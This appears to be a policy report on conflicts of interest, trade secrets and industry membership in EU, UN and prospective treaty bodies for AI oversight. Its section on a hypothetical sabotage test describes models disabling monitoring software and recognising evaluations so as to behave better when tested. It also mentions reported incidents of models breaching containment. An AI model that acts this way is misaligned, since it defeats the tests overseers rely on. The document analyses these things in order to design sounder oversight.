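An AI treaty body would probably face the problem of small numbers from the start, because few companies develop the most capable models. Maienza, a lawyer at a law firm, writes in *Trade secrets in the AI era* that an AI system's competitive edge often lies in how its developer trained it, not in the source code. Developers therefore increasingly rely on trade secrets alongside or instead of patents. They would presumably want to protect their training methods, the make-up of their training data, their trained models and information about their unreleased models.

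Not all of this would pass the legal test. Margoni and King think the test generally suits specific, well-defined know-how better than huge collections of training data gathered from public sources. Mylly (2023), in *Transparent AI*, also argues that some technical details of AI do not qualify as trade secrets. A treaty could go further and copy the Stockholm rule, so that developers could not call safety test results confidential. It would need an exception for results that would help someone misuse a model, where the reason for secrecy is security rather than competition.

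Under the EU's AI Act, as Margoni and King describe it, developers of general-purpose models must disclose different amounts of information to different audiences. They must give regulators technical documentation on request, give companies that build on a model what they need to use it lawfully, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 78 protects the trade secrets that regulators receive. Margoni and King read this protection as limited, because EU trade secrets law allows disclosure that other EU law requires or permits. They want developers to prove that secrecy is necessary and an independent authority to decide.

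Gauci (2025), a lawyer in Malta, is less optimistic. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, he argues that Article 78 makes regulators justify their requests while firms can claim secrecy with little evidence, and that the Act has no proper procedure for settling disputes over these claims. He would give firms 30 days to substantiate a claim, after which regulators would see the material in a secure setting. He also wants secure facilities where technical experts could examine a system in confidence.

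Both articles rely on a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. The court held that such a company cannot refuse to explain an automated decision merely by citing trade secrets, and that an authority or a court must weigh the claim case by case. The ruling concerned data protection, so it does not settle what Article 78 means. It supports Margoni and King on who should decide but does little to address Gauci's complaint about delay. Delay matters a great deal for AI because a developer may have replaced the model before anyone rules on the claim.

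The Act also has a scientific panel, for which the Commission has recruited 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how they can see a developer's confidential information. To request it, the rapporteur (the panel member leading a task) needs the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members if all 60 seats are full. The EU's AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If the developer supplies the information, only the rapporteur and the task's other contributors, normally two, may read it, and only for a limited time. The AI Office can still refuse them access if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

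These rules should reassure developers, especially as the experts may not work for an AI provider. But they also make it harder for panel members to check secret evidence. A formal alert to the AI Office about a model needs the votes of a majority of the panel's members (at least 31 of 60). If the alert rests on a developer's confidential documents, most of those voting will have to rely on what three colleagues can tell them. By contrast, any member of the Stockholm committee who signs the non-disclosure declaration may read the confidential documents.

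## Industry members on international AI advisory bodies

The European Union keeps employees of AI providers off the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act. In February 2026, the United Nations appointed several employees of such companies to its own scientific panel. Neither panel advises the parties to a treaty, but the question of who may help write the advice arises for both, as it did for two bodies created in 2023.

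### Two earlier bodies

The UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI worked from October 2023 to September 2024. At least five of its 39 members had jobs at technology companies when it began: James Manyika at Google, Mira Murati at OpenAI, Natasha Crampton at Microsoft, Hiroaki Kitano at Sony and Nazneen Rajani at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Manyika was one of the body's two co-chairs. This count of employees leaves out members with other ties to the industry, such as Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

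The Advisory Body's members served in a personal capacity. The United Nations' *FAQ* about its newer panel describes the Advisory Body as a policy-oriented group, so a Google executive helped lead work on how the world should govern companies like Google. The body's best-known proposals were a scientific panel and a global dialogue, neither of which has regulatory power. That may reflect the companies' presence, or only what governments were likely to accept.

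Companies had a smaller part in the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned in 2023 and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed drafts of the 2025 edition. Their staff could point out a mistake about how developers train models, but could not insist on a change because independent experts controlled the text. The report thanks the companies by name but does not show which of their comments the writers accepted.

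Conflict-of-interest questions about the report have concerned its chair more than its reviewers. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes a £720,000 contract, without competition, that the British government announced in April 2025 for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. Mila was to employ researchers and writers who answered to Bengio as chair. The government prepared the conflicts assessment that the law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked it to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that the assessment exists.

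Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds AI safety research with money from government, industry and philanthropy. The programme awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The government says the board has no role in choosing grants. When asked, it did not say what interests the board's members had declared or whether any had stepped aside.

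Kahl objects that each institution checks its own decision and none has to show that it considered how an expert's roles interact. He makes no allegation against Bengio, who sits on the EU panel and also co-chairs the UN one. If three bodies that share a prominent member agree about a risk, governments should treat their agreement as somewhat less than three independent opinions.

### The EU's scientific panel

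Article 68 of the AI Act requires the panel's experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Providers include small firms that sell software for reading X-rays as well as frontier laboratories. Each expert must complete a declaration of interests for publication, and the EU's AI Office must manage potential conflicts. People could still disagree about whether a professor is independent of Google if she has a research grant from the company but does not work there.

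The AI Act scientific panel has been able to question companies without admitting their staff as members. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel's experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned recent incidents in which the companies had lost control of their models. They covered every case of a model breaching containment, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their safety practices.

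Like tobacco regulators, the EU can legally require information from companies that have no seat on an advisory body, but only if it knows what to ask for.

### What Resolution 79/325 requires

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Their annual report summarises existing research and should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Their remit excludes military uses of AI.

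No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. The affiliation limit stops one company from packing the panel, but twenty companies could still fill all 40 seats with two employees each, provided no nationality appeared more than twice. Employees of rival companies would do little to check one another if their employers all wanted the same answer, for instance on whether governments should test models before release.

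Candidates must disclose "all conflicts of interest" when nominated and keep doing so if appointed. These could include financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality or independence. During the negotiations, a June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. A later United Nations draft made disclosure compulsory but dropped those three adjectives, and the final text did the same.

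The duty therefore became stricter but less clear in scope. A candidate who believes that her job at a developer does not affect her judgment might conclude that she has no conflict to disclose. The words "may affect" count against that reading, and the UN's FAQ describes a broader duty for members to disclose any interest that *could* create a conflict.

The resolution does not specify who reads the disclosures, which conflicts should keep a candidate off the panel, when a member must recuse herself or whether the public may see any of this. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on fuller rules. By his account, governments argued about how independent of them the panel should be, but widely agreed that it needed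 protection from large technology companies. They nevertheless left the panel to write its own procedures, whereas member governments decide such rules at the IPCC.

### Who the 40 members are

More than 2,600 people applied for the posts. These are unpaid, so most members need another income. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office. Secretary-General António Guterres said when he presented his list at a press conference that members would be "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to a United Nations transcript. Members are independent in the narrow sense that they take no instructions, but the short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show that some have company jobs.

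| Main current tie in the biography | Members | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Large US technology company | 4 | Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce |
| Another company | 3 | Sberbank, Multiverse Computing, CoastGIS |
| University or research institute, plus a technology firm the member helped to found | 3 | Ghamut, Lelapa AI, MIM Solutions |
| University, with no such firm mentioned | 24 | Various |
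| Public research body or non-profit | 4 | CSIRO, AI Singapore, Zhejiang Lab, PATH |
| No employer named | 2 | |

Seven of the 40 members therefore hold company posts, and ten either hold a company post or co-founded a company. Some cases are debatable. The chief scientist of Salesforce is also a Stanford professor, and co-chair Maria Ressa, whom the table lists under universities, co-founded the news company Rappler. Jian Wang now directs a Chinese research laboratory but founded Alibaba Cloud. The biographies do not show whether he or the other founders still own shares.

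Companies are better represented on the panel than frontier laboratories. Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, and Maximilian Nickel leads research on frontier AI at Meta. The member from Microsoft runs its AI for Good laboratory in Kenya. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic. The panel therefore has enough company employees to raise suspicion of conflicts of interest, but few who are likely to know how the most capable models behave before release.

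The seven could also have more influence in some parts of the work than in others. The resolution lets the panel form working groups as needed and has no rule about who joins them. A group of eight chosen at random would include one or two company employees on average, but the panel would presumably choose people for their expertise, so a group on the newest models might well include three or four.

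*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) had suggested closing the main expert committee to anyone currently working for industry or government, while letting each working group of 15 to 20 people include up to three experts with industry ties. The seven could have contributed to working groups without sitting on the committee that drafts the annual report. The UN did not adopt this plan.

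### University posts and undisclosed ties

The 24 members listed under universities may also have ties to industry. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite a study by Abdalla and Abdalla in which a large majority of the computer science academics examined had at some point received money from, or worked for, a large technology company. A university job title would not reveal such ties, though many of them may be old or small.

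Casper and colleagues also report that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article, did not disclose the current company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The article argued that far-reaching regulation should meet a high standard of evidence. One of the five was vice-president of AI research at Meta. The others had co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale or :probabl, all of which future AI rules might affect.

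In October 2024 the article gained a disclaimer that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" and that the views were personal. The article still did not name the companies. Readers of such a note know that affiliations are missing, but not whose opinion to discount or in which direction. TEAP's rule is stricter because a member who withholds a confidential interest must also stay out of related work.

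Casper and colleagues disagree with the article's argument, which gave them a reason to look for faults in it, but anyone can check who founded a company. By their own account, the article argued against regulation but also called for testing, incident reporting and an investigation of transparency requirements. The omission does not show that the five authors' ties shaped the article's conclusions.

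The case matters for the UN panel, which summarises existing research and may rely on papers like this one.

### Ukraine's objection

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the debate. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and, according to the Inquirer, also complained that the selection had not been transparent.

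Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said the expert's close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", raised serious concerns about a potential conflict of interest. The UN's summary does not name him, but the only Russian on the list is Andrei Neznamov. He chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission and is managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, which means he runs part of the bank's AI work rather than the bank itself.

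Neznamov's post could create two kinds of interest, because Sberbank has a commercial stake in AI and the Russian state has a political one. The resolution calls for candidates to disclose professional interests, but it does not bar government advisers or employees of state companies. Ukraine had other reasons to object, since Russia had been at war with it for years. But its argument about employers would apply equally to the members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and the summary records no objection to them.

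Ukraine had no good way to press its case because governments voted on the whole list. A country with doubts about one person could only abstain or vote against the other 39 as well. A committee that reviewed individual declarations could have asked what Neznamov's job involved and whether he should stay out of some topics.

### Criticism of the panel's first report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026, when Guterres told it to both establish its working methods and deliver an assessment within a few months. It released its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) on 1 July.

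A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They object that readers cannot check for capture or verify the members' integrity, though they stress that they have no evidence of capture and do not doubt the members' integrity themselves.

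Their first complaint is about funding. The resolution instructed the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, which should be public. The report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology industry. It does not give the amounts, the conditions or the share provided in kind. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a donor paid 5 per cent of the costs, which would worry few people, or 80 per cent, which might worry more.

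The report also contains no declarations of individual members' interests. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee with recusal rules. They prefer itemised public disclosure to the IPCC's confidential forms, because the report itself warns about the power of a few companies.

Critics also accuse the panel of relying on evidence it distrusts. The report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its claims about what AI can do rest heavily on material from developers or organisations close to them. For example, flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on a personal blog, traces the report's claims about the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to two Anthropic web pages and a post by a participant in an Anthropic programme.

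If the blog is right about the sources, the criticism is fair. The company that built a model may be the only one able to describe it at first, but the panel could have stated that no independent test supported the claims, or cited one that did. Tucker and colleagues' own example, the estimated doubling time of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, is less convincing because the best-known estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models. METR does not sell a model, though it is not wholly independent of developers because it needs their cooperation to study unreleased systems.

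Tucker and colleagues' other main complaint is about the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which get much more space than inequality and other harms from existing systems. They observe that this emphasis matches the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members, and they ask for an explanation of how the panel ranked its topics.

Under the IPCC's rules, a scientist's belief that catastrophic risk is important would be bias rather than a conflict of interest. A research agenda can also create a financial interest, as LawZero's grant shows, because funders may give more to fields that a UN report treats as urgent. But the emphasis on loss of control may be right. The incidents that the EU panel asked OpenAI and Anthropic about later in the year make that emphasis easier to defend, although they do not provide the explanation that Tucker and colleagues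 requested.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the report's definition of AI avoids any reference to the people who develop and train the models. He presents the definition as an apparent attempt at neutrality, and his explanation does not rely on company influence. Such a definition could still suit developers who want to escape responsibility.

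The critics also have ties. Dignum was a member of the earlier UN Advisory Body, whose final report recommended creating the panel. She may want the panel to succeed and may have firm views about how it should have turned out. The article discloses her membership and its authors' research funding, and the editors add that their publication has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article therefore reveals more about its authors' interests than the UN report does about its members' interests.

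### What has changed since

The panel appears not to have published a reply to the critique. The UN's FAQ, written before the July meeting, already answers one of the critique's questions, whether governments can filter the panel's reports. It says the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", and the resolution does not give governments the line-by-line approval they have at the IPCC. On conflicts of interest, the FAQ only repeats that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests.

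There may be more safeguards than outsiders can see. Kahl writes that the UN assessed declarations of interests before nominating the members and, where necessary, agreed on measures that included recusal. If some members are recused from certain subjects, the public does not know which members they are. Whether the other members know may affect the questions they ask during drafting.

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. How much such a tie matters depends on the kind of financing. Donating to OpenAI when it was purely a non-profit gave the donor no ownership, whereas an investor in Anthropic gains if the company does well. Published declarations would let readers see which kind of financing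 was involved.

As of late November 2026, the panel does not seem to have published declarations of interest, a conflict-of-interest policy or its operating procedures. Britain urged the members to publish their procedures on the day the General Assembly appointed them. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, when governments can also reconsider its terms as they review the UN's wider agreement on digital technology.

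Recusal rules would be useful even though the panel only summarises research. According to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, the panel has proposed a Global AI Fund to help countries pool resources. Such a fund might spend much of its money on computing power and models from large technology companies, including some that employ panel members. Those members could explain what computing power costs, but they should not help decide whether to recommend the fund.

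Technology companies can also make their case at the UN more directly. In July 2026 the ITU convened an AI for Good Global Commission. Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* lists senior figures from Salesforce, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia among its members. They openly represent their companies, which avoids the ambiguity of serving in a personal capacity. But the ITU also helped review candidates for the scientific panel and supplies staff to the panel's secretariat. Salesforce's chief executive co-chairs the commission while the company's chief scientist sits on the panel, and the limit of two members per affiliation does not cover such links.

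### The four bodies compared

| Body | Company members | Disclosure | Publication | Recusal | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Advisory Body, 2023–24 | At least 5 of 39 | Rules unclear | No declarations known | Rules unclear | Rules unclear |
| International AI Safety Report | Companies review drafts | Government assessed conflicts for the Mila contract | Assessment not published | Rules unclear | Rules unclear |
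| EU scientific panel | None may work for an AI provider | Every expert | Required by the AI Act | AI Office manages conflicts | Few experts may read companies' secrets |
| UN scientific panel | 7 of 40, plus 3 founders | At nomination and afterwards | No declarations known | Reportedly agreed where necessary | Not covered by the resolution |

Resolution 79/325 has no confidentiality rule, which affects information moving in both directions. A member who works for an AI developer will see drafts before her employer's rivals do, and the resolution, unlike TEAP's rules, does not forbid her to exploit them.

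An industry member may have information about her employer's models that the panel needs. Unless there is an agreed way to share it, her employment contract will probably prevent her from disclosing it. The EU panel can ask the AI Office to demand the same information from the company, but the UN panel has no such power.

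## Using frontier-lab expertise in an AI treaty body

No treaty body yet sets binding rules for the most capable AI models, so there is no such body's technical panel to study. Governments that created such a body would have to decide what role to give people from frontier laboratories, the companies that develop these models. They could borrow many rules from the ozone, climate and chemicals bodies, but several facts about AI would make those rules harder to apply.

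The early ozone panels could consult the CFC manufacturers' customers instead of the manufacturers, but a frontier laboratory's customers see only the finished model, not how the laboratory trained it, how it behaved in internal tests or what the next model can do. Only a few companies have this knowledge, and the treaty would regulate all of them.

Many frontier-lab employees also own shares in their companies. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of what could be major stock market listings. An engineer with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if a panel's finding cut her company's value by 5 per cent. She therefore has a direct financial stake in the panel's report, unlike someone on a fixed salary.

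Developers run many of the tests themselves, and outsiders do not always accept their reading of the results. In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests models, reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One reason was that a survey about use of the model provided little evidence about the overall risk because of problems with its sample size and questions.

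The evidence also goes out of date quickly. METR (2026) reviewed a version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk dated 11 February and had received a revised version by 3 March, while the parties to the Montreal Protocol normally meet once a year. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, unequal access to information and concentrated resources as conditions that make regulatory capture more likely, and AI has all three.

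### Research on capture in AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts about how companies influence American policy. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, mostly with people from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most for AI.

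Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Ten interviews covered influence over academic research, and nine covered companies withholding information or sharing it selectively. Influence over the media and deference to the industry's status each came up in seven. Only one expert mentioned companies flooding officials with information, the danger that Wagner described in other fields.

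Most of the experts did not believe that the industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about rules that were too weak, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. The counts reflect what these experts considered important, not how often companies tried to influence policy or whether they succeeded. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models, so the sample leaves out the people who could best describe the companies' intentions.

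The finding on agenda-setting matters most for a treaty panel, because recusal comes too late to stop a company from influencing the question. A former congressional staffer also told the researchers that companies prefer to fight over technical details, where they know more than officials and can produce more figures. A technical panel spends nearly all its time on such details, so it needs some members or staff who can argue about them without relying on a company.

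In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances of 27 mechanisms. These counts are somewhat unreliable because a quarter of the articles came from a collection about capture, and the two people labelling each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles. They settled the rest by discussion. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

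The paper's ten cases of people moving between government and industry are more useful here. In four of them, an official had changed jobs but still held a stake in a company while in public office.

### Who supplies evidence to regulators

A panel that keeps company employees out of its meetings can still invite written submissions. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined what such submissions contain in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI, excluding mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and tested its accuracy on comments they had labelled by hand.

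Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies each cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. The researchers concluded that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence.

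That conclusion is reasonable for citations, but citations are a poor measure of what a company knows. An engineer who describes an unpublished experiment has nothing to cite, and a citation count does not show when a company has left out a bad result. Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether any of the evidence changed a regulator's mind.

Companies cited their own work, but so did other commenters. More than half of these citations came from 38 of the 779 commenters, a group that included businesses, trade associations, universities and civil society groups. But when businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38 per cent for universities. A treaty panel could ask everyone to mark their own work in a submission and to attach the data behind any unpublished claim.

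### Do employees speak for their employers?

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", about the speed of AI development. The industry paid their salaries, and many probably owned shares in it, yet they took a public position on a question their employers would normally answer for them. A panel that treated every lab employee as a company spokesperson would misjudge some of these people.

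The letter is weaker evidence about how they would behave on a panel. The signatories chose themselves, and the number of signatures does not show what share of staff agreed. Some of their employers may have agreed too. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "slower pace" in developing advanced models, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

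An engineer who wants the whole industry to slow down can also understate a fault in her own company's model. A general slowdown would put her company at little disadvantage to its rivals, but a published fault might harm it badly. The letter is therefore better evidence of its signatories' opinions on policy than of how frank they would be about their own products.

Speaking frankly can also be risky for lab employees. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders. A treaty could require its parties to protect staff who answer a panel's questions, though a law cannot easily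 stop an employer from passing someone over for the next project.

### A safety test that models recognise

Suppose a treaty annex lets a developer release a model only after the model passes a sabotage test. The tester puts the model in a simulated company network where it could switch off its monitoring software. The model passes if it does this in no more than 1 per cent of runs. A year later, staff at several laboratories report that their newest models can recognise the simulation, and behave better when they do.

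The problem is realistic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

If a model never sabotages its monitor when it recognises the test, the test result is

(1 − r) × m,

where r is the share of runs in which it recognises the test and m is its rate of sabotage in the other runs. Suppose r is 90 per cent and m is 5 per cent. The test result is then 0.5 per cent, and the model passes comfortably. But if it behaves in real use as it does when it fails to recognise the test, it will sabotage its monitor in one run out of 20.

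A panel can correct for this only if it knows r, which the laboratory is best placed to estimate from the model's written reasoning and internal workings. The same test result of 0.5 per cent implies a real rate of 1 per cent if r is 50 per cent, and 10 per cent if r is 95 per cent. A laboratory that measured r at 90 per cent but reported 50 per cent would make a dangerous model appear just safe enough to release.

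The panel also can't easily tell which way laboratory staff would lean. If a discredited test meant no testing until the parties agreed on a new one, a company would gain by exaggerating the test's flaws. If it meant stricter interim rules, the company would gain by playing them down. A company that had already built a replacement test would want the panel to adopt it. The model of biased advice assumes the panel knows the expert's bias, so it offers little help here.

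### What laboratory staff could do

The panel's work on the report has six steps, and the four designs give laboratory staff different roles in them.

| Step | Full members | Members subject to recusal | Witnesses only | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posing the question | Help to word it | Comment, but do not choose the wording | Report the problem and comment on the wording | No role |
| Supplying evidence | Share what their employers allow | Share the same, and answer questions after stepping back | Submit data and answer questions | No personal role, though firms may send documents |
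| Challenging it | Question everyone's evidence | Question evidence on unrelated matters | Comment on methods when asked | No role |
| Drafting | Write the text | Write unrelated parts | Point out factual errors in a draft | No role |
| Voting | Vote | Vote only on unrelated matters | No vote | No vote |
| Adoption | Explain the report to the parties, which decide | Explain the parts they wrote | Attend as observers, if the parties admit them | No role |

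A panel asked "Can models recognise this test?" could write a very different report from one asked "Should developers still have to use this test?" A company that wanted to escape testing would prefer the second question, because an honest expert might answer no before a replacement test existed. The secretariat could collect suggested questions from laboratories, publish them and let members without laboratory ties choose the wording.

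The laboratories would have to measure r in the same way for their evidence to be useful. The panel could give them all the same instructions, ask for complete records of the runs and have someone else recalculate the result. Engineers from rival laboratories could then challenge the method. They would be good at spotting flaws such as a search for the word "test" that missed a model describing the network as "suspiciously tidy". But full records might reveal how a company trains or monitors its models, so rivals should normally see only the method.

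Drafting AI safety tests raises a problem that the ozone panels did not have, because a refrigerant behaves the same whether or not its manufacturer has read the test instructions. A laboratory that knows a test's exact scenarios can train its models on them, and could do so by accident if the scenarios ended up in its training data. Laboratory staff, however honest, should therefore not see the hidden parts of a replacement test.

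### How each design could fail

| Design | Withheld facts | Slanted advice | Advantage over rivals | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full members | Moderate risk, since employers may forbid sharing | High risk, since staff help to write the report | High risk, since staff see rivals' data and the new test | Early warning, but members can hold up consensus |
| Members subject to recusal | Moderate risk | Low risk once they step back | Moderate risk, since they may have seen earlier papers | Time lost deciding who must step back |
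| Witnesses only | Moderate risk, since the panel may ask the wrong questions | Some risk in answers, little in drafting | Low risk if the panel hears them separately | Time needed for hearings |
| Excluded | High risk | Low risk from members, but company documents may be slanted | Low risk | High risk, since the panel may learn of the problem late |

In this example, full membership for laboratory engineers would probably help the panel hear of the problem early. The engineers could also work with the other members on a better test, much as the ozone engineers developed substitutes together. But people with a stake in the outcome would help decide whether their own models had to undergo a harder test.

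Recusal works badly here, as it does on any question that affects many members at once, because the test applies to every laboratory. If all the laboratory members recuse themselves, the panel works much like one that admits laboratory staff only as witnesses. If the panel lets them stay because it needs their knowledge, they are full members again. An exception for people who make a unique contribution would not resolve this, because staff at several laboratories know about the problem.

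Excluding industry experts protects the drafting from conflicts of interest but could leave the panel unaware that the test has failed. In the example, laboratory staff reported the problem. An outside researcher might eventually discover it, but perhaps only after companies had released several models that passed a worthless test.

The witness-only design is the best option, provided that witnesses can also raise problems uninvited. It would lose some of the joint problem-solving that full membership allows, but the secretariat could recover part of this by holding open workshops on test design. Laboratory engineers would propose methods at the workshops, and the panel would later choose among them and write the hidden scenarios.

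None of the four designs removes the delay caused by the parties' timetable. If laboratory staff reported the problem just after an annual meeting, a new annex would have to wait almost a year. The parties could let the panel replace the test scenarios itself and leave any change to the 1 per cent limit to governments. That would be much faster, but it would give the panel a power that most technical panels lack and strengthen the case for keeping laboratory staff out of its decisions.

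### Selling shares, changing payroll and waiting

A panel could require laboratory staff who join it to accept **divestment**, the sale of the shares that create the conflict. This removes the financial interest most likely to gain value from a favourable report. But employees of an unlisted company may have no easy way to sell, and they may not yet own shares promised for future years of work. Employees who expected their shares to triple in value would also have a strong reason to turn down an unpaid seat. If they did sell, they would still have ties to the company through their salaries and colleagues.

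Under a **paid secondment**, an industry expert would leave her company's payroll for a year or two and work for the treaty body. The panel would get a member with recent knowledge who doesn't report to a laboratory manager. However, the treaty body might have to pay far more than its usual salaries. Fewer people would apply without a right to return to their old jobs, but that right would give them a reason not to upset their employers.

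A treaty body should also pay its own secondees, if necessary from a fee charged to all the laboratories. Wei and colleagues describe companies funding posts in Congress for staff with technical backgrounds. A former congressional staffer told them that more technical expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This may improve the rules, since badly informed offices can make bad proposals, but it also benefits the companies.

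**Waiting periods** keep people from moving directly between a lab and the panel. A wait before appointment gives an expert's loyalty to her former employer time to weaken, but in AI her knowledge also becomes outdated. If half of what an engineer knew about current models went out of date each year, a two-year wait would leave the panel with a quarter of it. A short wait, combined with requiring her to sell her shares in the lab, would probably be a better compromise.

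A waiting period before former panel members can take industry jobs makes it harder for a company to reward a helpful member with a job, and gives her knowledge of rivals' secrets time to go out of date. One expert told Wei and colleagues that few credible leaders in AI policy both lack industry ties and would refuse an industry job after government. A long waiting period could therefore deter many of the people a panel wants, unless the treaty body paid them during it. Wei and colleagues support stronger limits on jobs after government, but say that governments must balance them against the need for expertise.

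### In-house staff and a duty to answer

A treaty body with its own technical staff would depend less on these arrangements. Its employees could rerun the sabotage test, question witnesses and spot a misleading measurement. The national AI safety institutes offer a partial model. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies that evaluate models but have no regulatory powers.

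The institutes' budgets show how much the cost could vary. In 2024, Britain's institute had around £100 million to last until 2030 and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. A treaty body could share the cost by borrowing people from the institutes, but those people would bring their governments' interests with them. Araujo and colleagues also report analysts' concern that the institutes' close ties to industry might affect their impartiality. In-house staff would still need the laboratories' cooperation to study an unreleased model.

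The parties could compel that cooperation by passing laws that require firms to answer the panel's questions. In the example, each developer would have to report its measurement of r, explain how it measured it and hand over the records within a fixed time. Firms should also have to report, unprompted, any sign that a required test no longer works, because the panel might not think to ask whether models recognised the test.

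The usual objection is that a company can comply without being helpful. It can give a narrow answer, bury the important record among thousands of others or claim secrecy. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees warned that companies may stall when officials ask questions. A country that hosts a leading laboratory might also enforce the duty half-heartedly. Penalties for false or incomplete answers would help, but only if someone else could check the answers.

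### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators working inside a laboratory might discover it. In September 2026, Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies have since done so, but on very different terms.

Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and tools comparable to those of its own risk staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the newsletter thezvi, sets out the agreements' terms and welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge.

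| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to risk staff, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Agreed models, data and staff | Selected models, safety evaluations and staff |
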